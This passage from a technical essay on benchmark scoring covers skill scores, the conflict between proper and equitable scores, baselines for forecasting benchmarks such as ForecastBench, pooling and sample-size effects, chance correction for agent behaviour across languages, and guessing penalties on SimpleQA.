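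The top of the scale is harder to interpret. Wheatcroft (2019) argues in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that a skill of 1 is often unattainable, because even the best possible forecaster would have to state probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A skill of 0.4 might be close to the limit for one set of events and far below it for another. Wheatcroft prefers to report the difference between the system's score and the baseline's. This difference has the same zero point as the skill score, so it gives a constant forecast no more credit.

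### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score combines two qualities that an equitable score keeps apart. Take all the items for which a system states the same probability r, and let o be the share of them on which the event happened. By the algebra used to prove propriety, their average penalty is (r − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over all such groups gives

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + outcome variance.

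Miscalibration is the average of (r − o)², discrimination is the average of (o − p)², and outcome variance is p(1 − p). Outcome variance depends only on the test items, not on the system. With the base rate as its baseline, the Brier skill score is discrimination minus miscalibration, all divided by outcome variance. In the long run a trivial policy has no discrimination, so its skill score can't be above zero.

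The table applies this to the X-ray benchmark, in which 70% of suspicious images, 10% of doubtful ones and 0.75% of clear ones show a fracture. The outcome variance is 0.0475.

| Stated chance of a fracture (suspicious / doubtful / clear) | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier skill score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 10% / 0.75% | 0 | 0.0187 | 0.0288 | 0.39 | 0 |
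| 90% / 20% / 0% | 0.0032 | 0.0187 | 0.0320 | 0.33 | 0.030 |
| 100% / 50% / 0% | 0.0292 | 0.0187 | 0.0580 | −0.22 | 0.082 |
| 5% for every image | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% for every image | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.2500 | −4.26 | 0.450 |

The first three systems sort the images identically, so they have the same discrimination. The third scores below a constant forecast of 5% because it assigns a 50% chance of a fracture to images of which only 10% show one. Its low score gives a hospital good reason not to act on the stated probabilities, but would mislead someone who could recalibrate the system and wanted to know how well it sorts the images.

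The second system has the opposite problem. Its skill is a respectable 0.33, but doubtful images show a fracture only half as often as it predicts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a language model can likewise have a good Brier score while being overconfident, if it separates events from non-events well. Anyone who plans to weigh such a model's probabilities against costs needs to check calibration separately.

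The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts. A system that always states the base rate puts every forecast in one bin, where the gap is zero. A benchmark that ranked models by calibration error alone would therefore give this constant policy a perfect score, level with the well-calibrated system in the first row and ahead of the second system, which is far more useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

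Testers also need bins to measure discrimination when a system seldom states the same probability twice. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a paper on how language models revise their forecasts, uses five bins of equal width. On the X-ray benchmark, such bins would group the 10% and 0.75% forecasts together, and the first system's measured discrimination would fall from 0.0187 to 0.0176. The drop is small here but would be larger on a benchmark where most useful distinctions were between small probabilities.

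### Why a smooth proper score can't be equitable

It would be convenient to have a score for probabilities that was both proper and equitable. In 2008 Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that, for yes/no events, no score in a large class is both. Let S₁(r) be the penalty for stating r when the event happens, and S₀(r) the penalty when it doesn't. Their proof assumes that both penalties change smoothly with r, and that the score for each forecast doesn't depend on the others. Writing S₁′(r) and S₀′(r) for the slopes, the two properties require the following for every r between 0 and 1:

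- Propriety: rS₁′(r) + (1 − r)S₀′(r) = 0, because someone who believes r must not gain by moving slightly away from it.
- Equitability: pS₁′(r) + (1 − p)S₀′(r) = 0, because the expected penalty at the base rate p must be the same for every r.

The first equation requires the ratio S₀′/S₁′ to equal −r/(1 − r), and the second requires it to equal −p/(1 − p) for a fixed p. These values differ unless r = p, so at every other r both equations can hold only if both slopes are zero. A smooth score that satisfies both must therefore give the same penalty whatever the forecaster states, which would make it useless.

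Jolliffe and Stephenson concluded that propriety is the more fundamental requirement and that equitability is "largely irrelevant" to probability forecasts, though highly relevant to yes/no forecasts. Jolliffe took the same view in a paper on hedging published the same year. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspected that the two properties also conflict for skill scores that depend on the whole sample, but they did not prove it.

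A designer who insists on equitability could give up propriety instead, but the score can then reward forecasters for overstating their certainty. Taggart and Loveday describe a score for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's seasonal forecasts, which give probabilities for three equally common categories. The score is the average of the LEPS points for the three categories, weighted by the stated probabilities. It is equitable because LEPS is. But a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 5%, 65% and 30% averages 0.15 points by stating them. She does best by declaring the highest category certain, which averages 0.23 points, even though she gives that category only a 30% chance.

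Propriety seems the right choice between the two, since a suitable baseline can still deny constant forecasts all credit.

### Taggart and Loveday's counterexample

Jolliffe and Stephenson's proof requires both slopes to be zero away from the base rate, but it doesn't rule out a score that jumps at the base rate. In 2026 Taggart and Loveday used such a jump to construct a score that is both proper and equitable. If the forecaster states more than the base rate p and the event doesn't happen, the penalty is p. If she states p or less and the event happens, the penalty is 1 − p. Otherwise there is no penalty. With p = 0.2, the penalties are:

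| Stated probability | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20% or lower | 0.8 | 0 |

The score is equitable because every constant forecast receives an average penalty of 0.16. A constant forecast above 20% receives a penalty of 0.2 on the 80% of occasions when the event doesn't happen, and one of 20% or lower receives a penalty of 0.8 on the 20% when it does.

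It is also proper. As with "yes" under the Peirce score, a statement above the base rate has the lower expected penalty exactly when the forecaster's belief is above the base rate, so an honest statement is always on the better side. It is not strictly proper, because all statements on the same side of the base rate have the same expected penalty. A forecaster who believes 60% has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 whether she states 21%, 60% or 99%.

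This score is the Peirce score in another form. It treats a stated probability above the base rate as "yes" and any other as "no". Its average penalty is p(1 − p)(1 − H + F), so dividing by p(1 − p) and subtracting the result from 1 gives H − F. On the X-ray benchmark, the first three systems in the table would all score 0.72, because each puts the suspicious and doubtful images above 5% and the clear ones below. One system claims a 50% chance of a fracture for every doubtful image, and this would not lower its score.

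Taggart and Loveday give a similar example for a related score for whole distributions. Temperatures at a place average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and a forecaster expects 28 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. She could state a standard deviation of 1, 2, 6 or 9 instead without changing her expected score.

No equitable score can entirely avoid this kind of indifference if forecasters may state the base rate. When an event has probability p, equitability requires every stated probability to have the same expected penalty, but strict propriety requires p to have a lower expected penalty than any other. These requirements contradict each other, and the argument doesn't assume smoothness.

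For yes/no events, an equitable and proper score also cannot distinguish between two stated probabilities on the same side of p. The expected penalty for each statement, graphed against the event's true probability, is a straight line, and equitability makes all these lines meet at p. Suppose two statements above p, such as 30% and 90%, have different lines. One line is then lower than the other everywhere to the right of p, so the same statement is better for someone who believes 30% and for someone who believes 90%. One of them would gain by misreporting, which propriety forbids, so the two lines must be the same. The same argument applies to any two statements below p.

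So the title of Jolliffe and Stephenson's paper, that proper scores can "never" be equitable, is true of strictly proper scores. Their introduction defines "proper" in roughly that sense, as optimized *only* by stating one's true belief. Taggart and Loveday's score is an exception under the usual, weaker definition, but as a benchmark score it offers little that the Peirce score doesn't. A designer who also cares about the size of the stated probabilities will need the Brier or logarithmic score with a baseline.

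### Benchmarks for language models that forecast events

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks language models for the probabilities of future events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. The organizers generate the rest from databases, for example by asking whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the benchmark's main metric, the Brier Index, as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always states 50% gets 50. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results, describes 50 as the score for "an uninformed guess".

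A constant forecast can earn more than 50, however. Before ForecastBench's adjustment for question difficulty, always stating the base rate p earns 100 × (1 − √[p(1 − p)]). This is 60 if 20% of the answers are "yes" and 78 if 5% are. The best constant forecast earns 50 only when exactly half of the answers are "yes".

Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, measured how much this matters on ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. He compared four systems, including his own, BLF, with a baseline that uses no language model. For database questions, the baseline gives the base rate for the question's source and type, so its forecast is constant within each type. The table gives each system's Brier Index on the database questions. Two of the systems submitted forecasts for only one of the two months, so the last column compares each system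 with the baseline on the questions that both forecast.

| | Brier Index | Compared with the base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | −8.3 |
| Base rate for each type of question | 58.3 | 0 |
| BLF | 62.7 | +4.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.4 | +4.7 |
| Cassi | 59.6 | +1.3 |
| Foresight-32B | 57.6 | −2.3 |

On the published scale, all four systems score well above 50. But only BLF and Grok did significantly better than the base rates, and forecasting the base rates, which requires no model, would have achieved nearly two-thirds of BLF's lead over a constant 50%. In terms of Brier scores, BLF's skill is about 0.44 relative to a constant 50% and 0.20 relative to the base rates. With market questions included, the baseline's overall index was 69.9, and only BLF beat it significantly. Since Murphy designed BLF, an independent test would be better evidence of its lead, but this doesn't affect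 the strength of the baseline.

The baseline for market questions was the market price. Copying the price isn't strictly a trivial policy, because the price is part of the input, but it requires no judgement about the event. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated how this policy would score on ForecastBench, whose prompts can include a price from ten days before the forecast is due. In August 2026, submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The organizers' baseline models scored 68.1 when they had the price and 51.5 when they didn't. A reader who took 50 as the zero point would credit the models that had the price with 18 points of forecasting ability, even though they would have scored higher by copying it.

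Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. The article says the comparison uses the market price entrants were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the due date, which was more recent and more accurate. The result is less stark but still poor against the price entrants were shown, with 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scoring no higher than an entry that copied it.

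The copier's score also changes over time. ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from each forecast's, then adds back the average market error for all questions before calculating the index. As harder questions entered the pool, the index for submitting the due-date price fell from 76.3 in April to 72.3 in August. The human superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and hadn't changed. Dominus suggests publishing the copier's score as a line on the leaderboard, which would take the organizers almost no effort.

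The index is also not strictly proper on a single question. Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that it must be strictly proper because it always moves in step with the Brier score, but that isn't enough. On one question, the index equals 100 × (1 − |r − y|), which is the linear score reversed so that higher is better. A forecaster who believes 70% would expect 58 points for stating 70% and 70 points for stating 100%. The institute published a correction after a reader pointed this out. The problem is minor over hundreds of questions, because the average Brier score is then close to its expected value, which honest forecasts minimize.

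Other benchmarks use the same weak zero point or none. The forecasting site Metaculus has a Baseline Score, a version of the logarithmic score that gives 0 points for stating 50% and 100 for a certain and correct forecast. If 20% of events happen, always stating 20% earns 28 points on average. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another forecasting system, quotes the Brier penalty of 0.25 for a constant 50% as its baseline. That figure also doesn't carry over to questions with several possible answers. *Forecast-Dojo* uses a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all K possible answers, so giving them equal probabilities incurs a penalty of 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two answers and 0.9 for ten.

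Prophet Arena, which tests language models on prediction-market questions, publishes one score without a baseline and another that depends on the market. Li (2025) explains in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* that the default is the plain Brier score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a later paper on the same benchmark, warns that plain Brier scores can mislead because an event may be hard to predict a week ahead and almost certain a few hours before it is settled. The paper therefore uses the market's forecast as a reference.

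The other score is the average return from betting one dollar per event based on the model's probabilities. In the default version, the whole dollar goes on the outcome for which the model's probability is highest relative to the market price. Suppose the market probability of an event is 20%. Forecasts of 21% and 99% both lead to the same bet, which returns five dollars if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the market probability is right, every possible bet returns one dollar on average, including those based on a constant forecast of 50%. On each yes/no question, this score is equivalent to Taggart and Loveday's with the market price in place of the base rate. It gives constant forecasts no credit as long as the prices are accurate, but it ignores how far the model's probability is from the price.

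Market prices are a demanding baseline for forecasting systems. When two forecasters answer the same questions, the outcome variance cancels, and the difference between their Brier scores depends only on calibration and discrimination. According to *Foresight Arena*, prices in busy markets are usually well calibrated, so a system can gain mainly through better discrimination, and the possible gain is probably only 0.01 to 0.03. Differences this small are hard to detect because scores vary so much between questions. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, the choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores on the main set of questions, and the choice of model for 0.5%.

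The mix of questions also affects how much each kind of ability changes the score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 balanced questions, on which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the balanced questions has an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another forecaster knows nothing about the rare events beyond their base rate but cuts the penalty on the balanced questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. Predicting the rare events perfectly can lower the penalty by at most 0.0475 per rare-event question, because a constant forecast of 5% already has a penalty that low.

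A researcher can also set a rule, before any results come in, that a system must beat the trivial forecasts. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) did this for models that predict which brands a language model will name in its replies. In each of four main rounds, the chosen predictor had to beat a constant forecast, the overall rate of mentions and each brand's own past rate on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. All 162 replies also had to be collected, so that missing data couldn't help the predictor. The predictors passed in all four rounds. The brand's past rate was the most useful comparison, because a predictor can beat the overall rate just by learning that some brands are famous.

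## Small samples, pooled subsets and estimated baselines

If a benchmark pools groups of items with different base rates, a predictor can earn a high score, even under an equitable rule, by telling the groups apart without distinguishing between items within a group. A predictor that has learned only which brands are famous can do this. Small samples and badly estimated base rates can also give trivial policies credit that they would not get in theory.

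### Skill that comes from pooling

Suppose a benchmark has two subsets of 100 items each. The correct answer is "yes" for 90 items in subset A and for 10 in subset B. A system says "yes" to everything in A and "no" to everything in B. Because its answers are constant within each subset, its Peirce score is 0 in both. On the pooled items, however, it has 90 hits on the 100 "yes" items and 10 false alarms on the 100 "no" items, which gives a Peirce score of 0.8. A system that answers at random, saying "yes" 90% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, would average 0.64 on the pooled items.

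A formula shows where these points come from. Let p be the base rate, q the share of items to which the system says "yes", and P its Peirce score, with a subscript k for the values within subset k. Weighting each average by the number of items,

p(1 − p)P = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ)Pₖ + average of (pₖ − p)(qₖ − q).

The average containing Pₖ measures the system's ability within subsets, which is zero here. The other average is positive whenever the system says "yes" more often in subsets where "yes" is more often correct. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.25 gives 0.8.

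The meteorologist Thomas Hamill once published a score for five-day wind forecasts that was far better than experience suggested. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) showed how pooling data from places with different climates can produce such results. They imagined a planet with two islands where forecasting is impossible. Each day's temperature and its forecast were separate random draws from the island's own climate, and the event to forecast was a temperature above zero. When the islands had the same climate, the equitable threat score, the Brier skill score and a third common measure were all close to zero, as they should be. All three rose as the climates grew apart. If one island is above zero on 84% of days and the other on 16%, these random forecasts have a pooled Peirce score of 0.47.

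Pooling also gives subsets unequal weight, because the formula multiplies each subset's Peirce score by pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is small when nearly all the answers are the same. In another of Hamill and Juras's simulations, the forecasts were random on one island and closely followed the weather on the other. When the event was rare on both islands, the pooled equitable threat score was 0.19, about halfway between the islands' separate scores of 0 and 0.42. When the event occurred on 26% of days on the island with good forecasts, that island's score rose to 0.53 and the pooled score rose to 0.50, so the island with random forecasts barely affected the pooled score.

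The effect is large in real data too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts for points across the United States, which predicted whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day. The pooled equitable threat score was 0.415, but the average was about 0.28 when they sorted the points into six groups by how often such rain falls and scored each group separately. The forecasts had skill, but about a third of the pooled score came from combining different climates.

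Pooling results from different prompts causes the same problem in tests of language models. Researchers often use the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive item higher than a random negative one. A constant detector gets 0.5. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a paper on detecting deceptive replies, reports an AUROC of 0.732 for one detector within two sets of prompts. The AUROC rose to 0.793 when all the prompts were pooled, including some that asked the model for false answers. The paper warns that the pooled figure partly measures how well the detector can tell which prompt produced the reply.

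### Averaging scores or matching base rates

One remedy is to score each subset separately and average the scores. The system that says "yes" to all of A and "no" to all of B then gets 0. A pooled Brier skill score can instead use each subset's own base rate as the baseline, so that forecasting those rates earns 0, but Hamill and Juras point out that subsets with more varied outcomes still count for more. Averaging the subsets' skill scores keeps the same zero and removes that extra weight.

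The other remedy is to make the base rates equal. Forecasters can do this by changing the event, for example from "more than 5 mm of rain" to "more rain than on 90% of days at this place", but the new event may not be the one they wanted to forecast. A benchmark designer can select items. Keeping 10 "yes" and 10 "no" items from each subset of the invented benchmark would reduce the system's pooled score to 0, but would discard 160 of the 200 items. For a system with H = 0.8 and F = 0.2 in both subsets, the typical chance error in the score would then be 0.13, compared with 0.09 if all the items were kept and the two subsets' scores were averaged. If the designer had originally chosen 50 items of each kind for both subsets, the error would be 0.06. So it is best to match base rates while writing the benchmark, and to average the subsets' scores if the items already exist.

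Whether a pooled score is misleading depends on what someone concludes from it. Suppose subset A contains emails from strangers, most of them spam, and subset B contains emails from colleagues. A filter that blocks every stranger uses the content of its input, so its policy isn't strictly trivial, and it would classify 90% of the emails correctly. But a pooled score of 0.8 would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the filter can recognize a genuine email from a stranger. Publishing both the pooled and the averaged scores would show the difference.

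Averaging and pooling can disagree for other reasons. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false statements by language models, found that the choice changed the leading type of method on one of seven datasets. One method came first with an average AUROC of 0.731 but got 0.688 on the pooled data, where another method led with 0.728. The groups were cross-validation folds, parts of the data that the researchers held out in turn while fitting each method to the rest. Pooling therefore compares scores from separately fitted versions of a method, which may not be on the same scale.

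### How many items a benchmark needs

With only 10 "yes" items, each one changes the hit rate, and therefore the Peirce score, by 0.1. Stephenson gives the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of its chance error, as

√[H(1 − H)/n₁ + F(1 − F)/n₀],

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" items. Finley's score of 0.523 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.39 to 0.66. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 51 tornadoes. His 2,752 occasions without a tornado determine F so precisely that adding more would hardly help.

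The table shows how many items of each kind a balanced benchmark needs for a given margin of error, which is 1.96 standard errors.

| 95% margin of error | H = 0.5, F = 0.5 | H = 0.8, F = 0.2 | H = 0.9, F = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| ±0.10 | 192 | 123 | 69 |
| ±0.05 | 768 | 492 | 277 |

Adding "no" items can only partly make up for a shortage of "yes" items. With H = 0.8, a margin of ±0.10 requires at least 62 "yes" items however many "no" items there are, which is about half the number of "yes" items needed in a balanced benchmark. The formula assumes that items are independent, so ten questions about the same document may provide less evidence than ten about different documents.

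The formula fails when a rate is 0 or 1. If a system finds all 10 "yes" items, H(1 − H) is zero, which wrongly implies that the hit rate is known exactly. Stephenson recommends a different interval for single rates, which here runs from 72% to 100%.

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors of false answers on two small language models. Each model answered 200 trivia questions, but one got only 12 right and the other only 5. With so few correct answers, the 95% intervals for the detectors' AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, and no detector was clearly the best on either model.

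The ranking of the detectors nearly reversed from one model to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Mittal and Mittal conclude that rankings don't carry over between models. This is weak evidence because there were only four detectors. Four of the 24 possible orders have a correlation of −0.8 or lower with any given ranking, so two random rankings would disagree at least this strongly one time in six.

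### Setting the base rate in advance

The points in an equitable score have to match the base rate, so a wrong estimate of that rate can give constant policies credit. Suppose a designer expects 10% of answers to be "yes" and uses the usual Peirce score matrix, in which a hit earns 9 points and a false alarm loses 1. If 15% turn out to be "yes", always saying "yes" earns 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 = 0.50 points per item. For yes/no answers, a simple solution is to calculate H − F from the results, which gives every constant policy exactly 0.

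Stated probabilities are harder to handle. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the Brier skill score is proper only in large samples if its baseline uses the share of events in the test sample. The outcome of each question affects the baseline, and therefore how heavily a forecaster's errors count, even though she can't change the baseline herself.

On a test of four questions, a forecaster is certain that one event will happen and that two won't, and she gives the fourth a 50% chance. If the fourth event happens, half of the events have occurred and the baseline penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it doesn't, the baseline penalty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Her penalty is divided by the baseline penalty, so an error counts more when the event doesn't happen, and she gets her best expected score by stating 43%. On a test of 400 questions, with 100 events certain to happen, 299 certain not to and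 one at 50%, her best answer for the uncertain event is 49.8%.

Fixing the baseline penalty in advance makes the skill score proper again. A designer who writes questions with known answers can decide how many of each kind to include, so the share can't vary. For future events, the designer has to estimate the base rate from earlier questions, and the estimate may be wrong. If the designer expects 10% of events to happen, the fixed baseline penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If only 5% happen, a forecaster who always states 10% gets an average penalty of 0.05 and a skill score of 0.44.

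Wheatcroft prefers to report a difference, which avoids this problem. The designer chooses a constant forecast in advance, calculates its actual penalty on the test and subtracts the system's penalty from it. The chosen forecast then scores exactly 0, and the score is still proper because a system can't affect the constant forecast's penalty. Dividing the difference by a number fixed in advance, such as 0.09, also keeps the score proper. In the same example, the best constant forecast, 5%, would earn only 0.03.

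A baseline taken from the test sample also tends to make systems look slightly worse than they are. Hamill and Juras note that the sample's own base rate fits the sample better than the true rate does. For 20 independent questions with the same base rate, the baseline penalty is on average 5% too low.

### Lucky scores and how to test for them

A constant policy has a Peirce score of exactly 0 on any test that contains both "yes" and "no" items, but a random policy scores 0 only on average. If a policy chooses each answer by tossing a fair coin on a benchmark with 10 "yes" and 90 "no" items, its score has a standard deviation of 0.17 and exceeds 0.27 in about one attempt in 20. The best of 20 such attempts scores about 0.3 on average.

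A tester can check whether a score could be luck by calculating how often random answers with the same number of "yes" replies would do as well. Suppose a system says "yes" to 10 of these 100 items and gets three hits. Its Peirce score is 0.22, but random choice would produce three or more hits 6% of the time. With four hits, the score is 0.33 and the probability of doing at least as well by chance falls to 0.8%. Stephenson advises exact calculations like these when any of the four counts in the table is below 5, because the usual approximations are unreliable for such small counts. The exact calculations apply to a system chosen beforehand. If 20 worthless systems each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

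When there is no formula for chance scores, the tester can randomly shuffle the system's outputs among the items, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. The average of the shuffled scores estimates the chance level, and the share of them that equal or exceed the real score estimates the probability of doing at least as well by luck.

How the tester shuffles the answers determines which abilities count as chance. For the system that says "yes" to all of subset A and "no" to all of subset B, shuffling across the whole benchmark gives an average Peirce score of 0, so the system's 0.8 looks impressive. Shuffling only within each subset leaves every answer unchanged, so the chance level is also 0.8 and the system shows no skill above chance.

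Beating shuffled answers also doesn't show that a system uses the right information. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of detectors for false statements by language models, shuffles the correct labels 30 times for each high AUROC and checks that the average is near 0.5. Any detector would pass, since the expected AUROC with shuffled labels is always 0.5. The study's comparison with a text-only baseline is more informative. On two datasets, one detector beat chance but did worse than this baseline, so its score is poor evidence that it had found anything in the language model's internal workings.

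### The chance level for agents in different languages

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, August 2026) shows how much a measured chance level can change a result. The researchers tested whether language-model agents take the same steps when given the same task in a different language. They gave eight models tasks from six benchmarks in 41 languages. The agents could call five tools (search, calculate, translate, summarize and finish), and the researchers recorded the calls without carrying them out.

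Mukherjee and colleagues measured the similarity of two sequences of calls as twice the total length of their matching blocks divided by the combined length of the sequences, so identical sequences score 1. Because an agent may act differently when it repeats a task in the same language, they ran everything twice. They defined retention as the similarity between languages divided by the similarity between repeated runs in one language. With random variation in the models' word choices switched off, the four larger models that followed the required format all had a retention of 71% to 73%.

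This similarity measure gives high scores to trivial policies. An agent that always calls "finish" as its first action scores 1, and so does a pair of empty sequences. The model GPT-OSS-120B, which produced no readable sequence in 76% of its runs, had the two highest raw scores in the study. The researchers therefore dropped every pair with an empty sequence and reported the failures separately.

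Even after this, sequences for unrelated tasks were often similar, because there are only five tools and most sequences are short. To measure this similarity, Mukherjee and colleagues shuffled the task labels among sequences of the same language and similar length. Over 200 shuffles, the average chance level for the four models ranged from 0.35 on the benchmark with the longest sequences to 0.64 on another.

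The researchers corrected each similarity S for the chance level c by calculating (S − c)/(1 − c), which gives 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa and the usual correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests have the same form. On average, the four models had a similarity of 0.837 within a language and 0.606 between languages, with a chance level of 0.561. The corrected figures are 0.63 and 0.10, so retention, the between-language figure divided by the within-language figure, falls from 72% to 16%. When the researchers calculated retention separately for each model and benchmark before averaging, they got 15% to 18%.

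The correction also reversed the order of two smaller models. Qwen3-8B had higher raw retention than Gemma-3-4B (74% compared with 65%), but its sequences were so short that unrelated ones often matched. After correction, Qwen3-8B had 11% and Gemma-3-4B had 16%.

### When the correction misleads

When c is close to 1, dividing by 1 − c magnifies small errors. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B had a chance level c of 0.947 and a similarity between languages of 0.950, which gives a corrected similarity of 0.05. If the estimate of c were too low by 0.005, the true corrected similarity would be −0.05. Mukherjee and colleagues don't base any conclusion on this case.

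The chance level also depends on the system's outputs, so the corrected score breaks Gandin and Murphy's fixed-points condition, as kappa does. The average chance level was 0.45 for Qwen3-235B, which produced long sequences, and 0.62 for Gemma-3-27B. Two systems with the same raw similarity can therefore get different corrected scores, and a system can change its chance level by taking more or fewer steps.

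Finally, the shuffle may treat as chance some similarity that a user cares about. Suppose an agent translates every task into English, searches and then finishes, whatever the language. Its similarity and its chance level are both 1, so the corrected score is 0/0. Giving it no credit makes sense in a test of whether the agent adapts its steps to the task. But a company that has written safeguards around those three steps in English would want to know whether the agent takes the same steps in Hindi, and the uncorrected similarity measures that better.

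## Factual questions: giving no credit for always guessing or always abstaining

Most tests of factual knowledge count only right answers, so a language model with no knowledge of the subject can earn points by guessing but not by abstaining. If a test rewards abstention, however, a model that never answers may get a respectable score.

### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test with k options per question, the usual correction for guessing awards 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so random guessing averages 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), some standardized tests have long used negative marking, or partial credit for blanks, to discourage blind guessing.

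If a model answers every question and gets a share a of them right, its average score is

a − (1 − a)/(k − 1) = (ka − 1)/(k − 1) = (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

This score is accuracy rescaled so that chance gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. The rescaling doesn't change how models rank on a single test, but it helps when comparing results across tests. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.47 on a test with four options per question and 0.20 on a test with two.

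The penalty can change the ranking once models leave some questions blank. A blank scores 0, the same as a random guess on average, so a model with no idea of the answer gains nothing on average by guessing. A model that can rule out one option of four should still guess, because it averages 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.11.

### When one letter is correct too often

The correction assumes that each letter is correct equally often. If "C" is the correct answer to 32% of four-option questions, a model that always chooses "C" scores (0.32 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.09. Picking letters at random still averages 0, so a tester who tries only a random policy will miss the problem.

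The best remedy is to arrange the options so that each letter is correct for exactly a quarter of the questions. Shuffling them at random is less reliable. On a 100-question test, the most common letter will be correct about 30 times on average, and always choosing it would score about 0.07. With more runs, a tester can ask each question four times, moving every option along one place each time. Every letter is then correct once per question, and each constant policy scores exactly 0.

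If the test is already in use, its designers can treat the four letters as unordered categories and report rescaled balanced accuracy, which gives 0 to any policy that always picks the same letter. They could instead report (a − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32), which gives 0 to the best constant policy, but a random guesser would then score −0.10.

These remedies don't remove clues in the answer options, such as their length. Always picking the longest option isn't a trivial policy, because the model has to read the options, but it requires no knowledge of the subject. Designers can run this policy on the test too and rewrite the questions if it scores above chance.

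### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Questions with free-text answers have no fixed number of options from which to calculate a penalty. The designer can instead choose a confidence threshold t, and award 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns on average

q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

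Answering has a positive expected score exactly when q, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The correction for guessing on questions with k options is the same rule with t = 1/k, and plain accuracy is the rule with t = 0. Unlike a proper scoring rule for stated probabilities, this rule gives a model an incentive to reveal only whether its confidence is above or below t.

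The rule isn't equitable, because always abstaining earns 0 while a constant answer that is right on a share m of the questions earns an average of (m − t)/(1 − t) points per question. At t = 0.75, always choosing "C" on the test where it is correct 32% of the time earns −1.72 points per question, and replying "Paris" to every question on a varied free-text test would earn nearly −3.

The rule still meets the no-credit requirement if t is at least the share of questions that the best constant answer gets right. On a free-text test with varied answers, that share is close to zero, so even a small penalty is enough. On a yes/no test where 70% of the answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" would earn 0.40 points per question with t = 0.5, so t would have to be at least 0.7 to meet the requirement. The flat penalty in the invented benchmark, where 80% of the claims were true, is this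 rule with t = 0.8.

"Always guessing" can also describe a model that reads each question and gives its best answer, however unsure it is. This policy isn't trivial, and it earns credit whenever the model's accuracy is above t. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.20 at t = 0.5 without ever abstaining. That score reflects the model's knowledge but doesn't show that it can recognize which of its answers are doubtful.

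### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI reports SimpleQA results for an older model, o4-mini, and a newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstains far more often. The scores below are points per 100 questions, calculated from those results.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
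| Score at t = 0 (accuracy) | 22 | 24 |
| Score at t = 0.25 | 13 | −1 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-thinking-mini. A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. The two models tie when the penalty is 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04, so GPT-5-thinking-mini is ahead at any threshold above about 4%.

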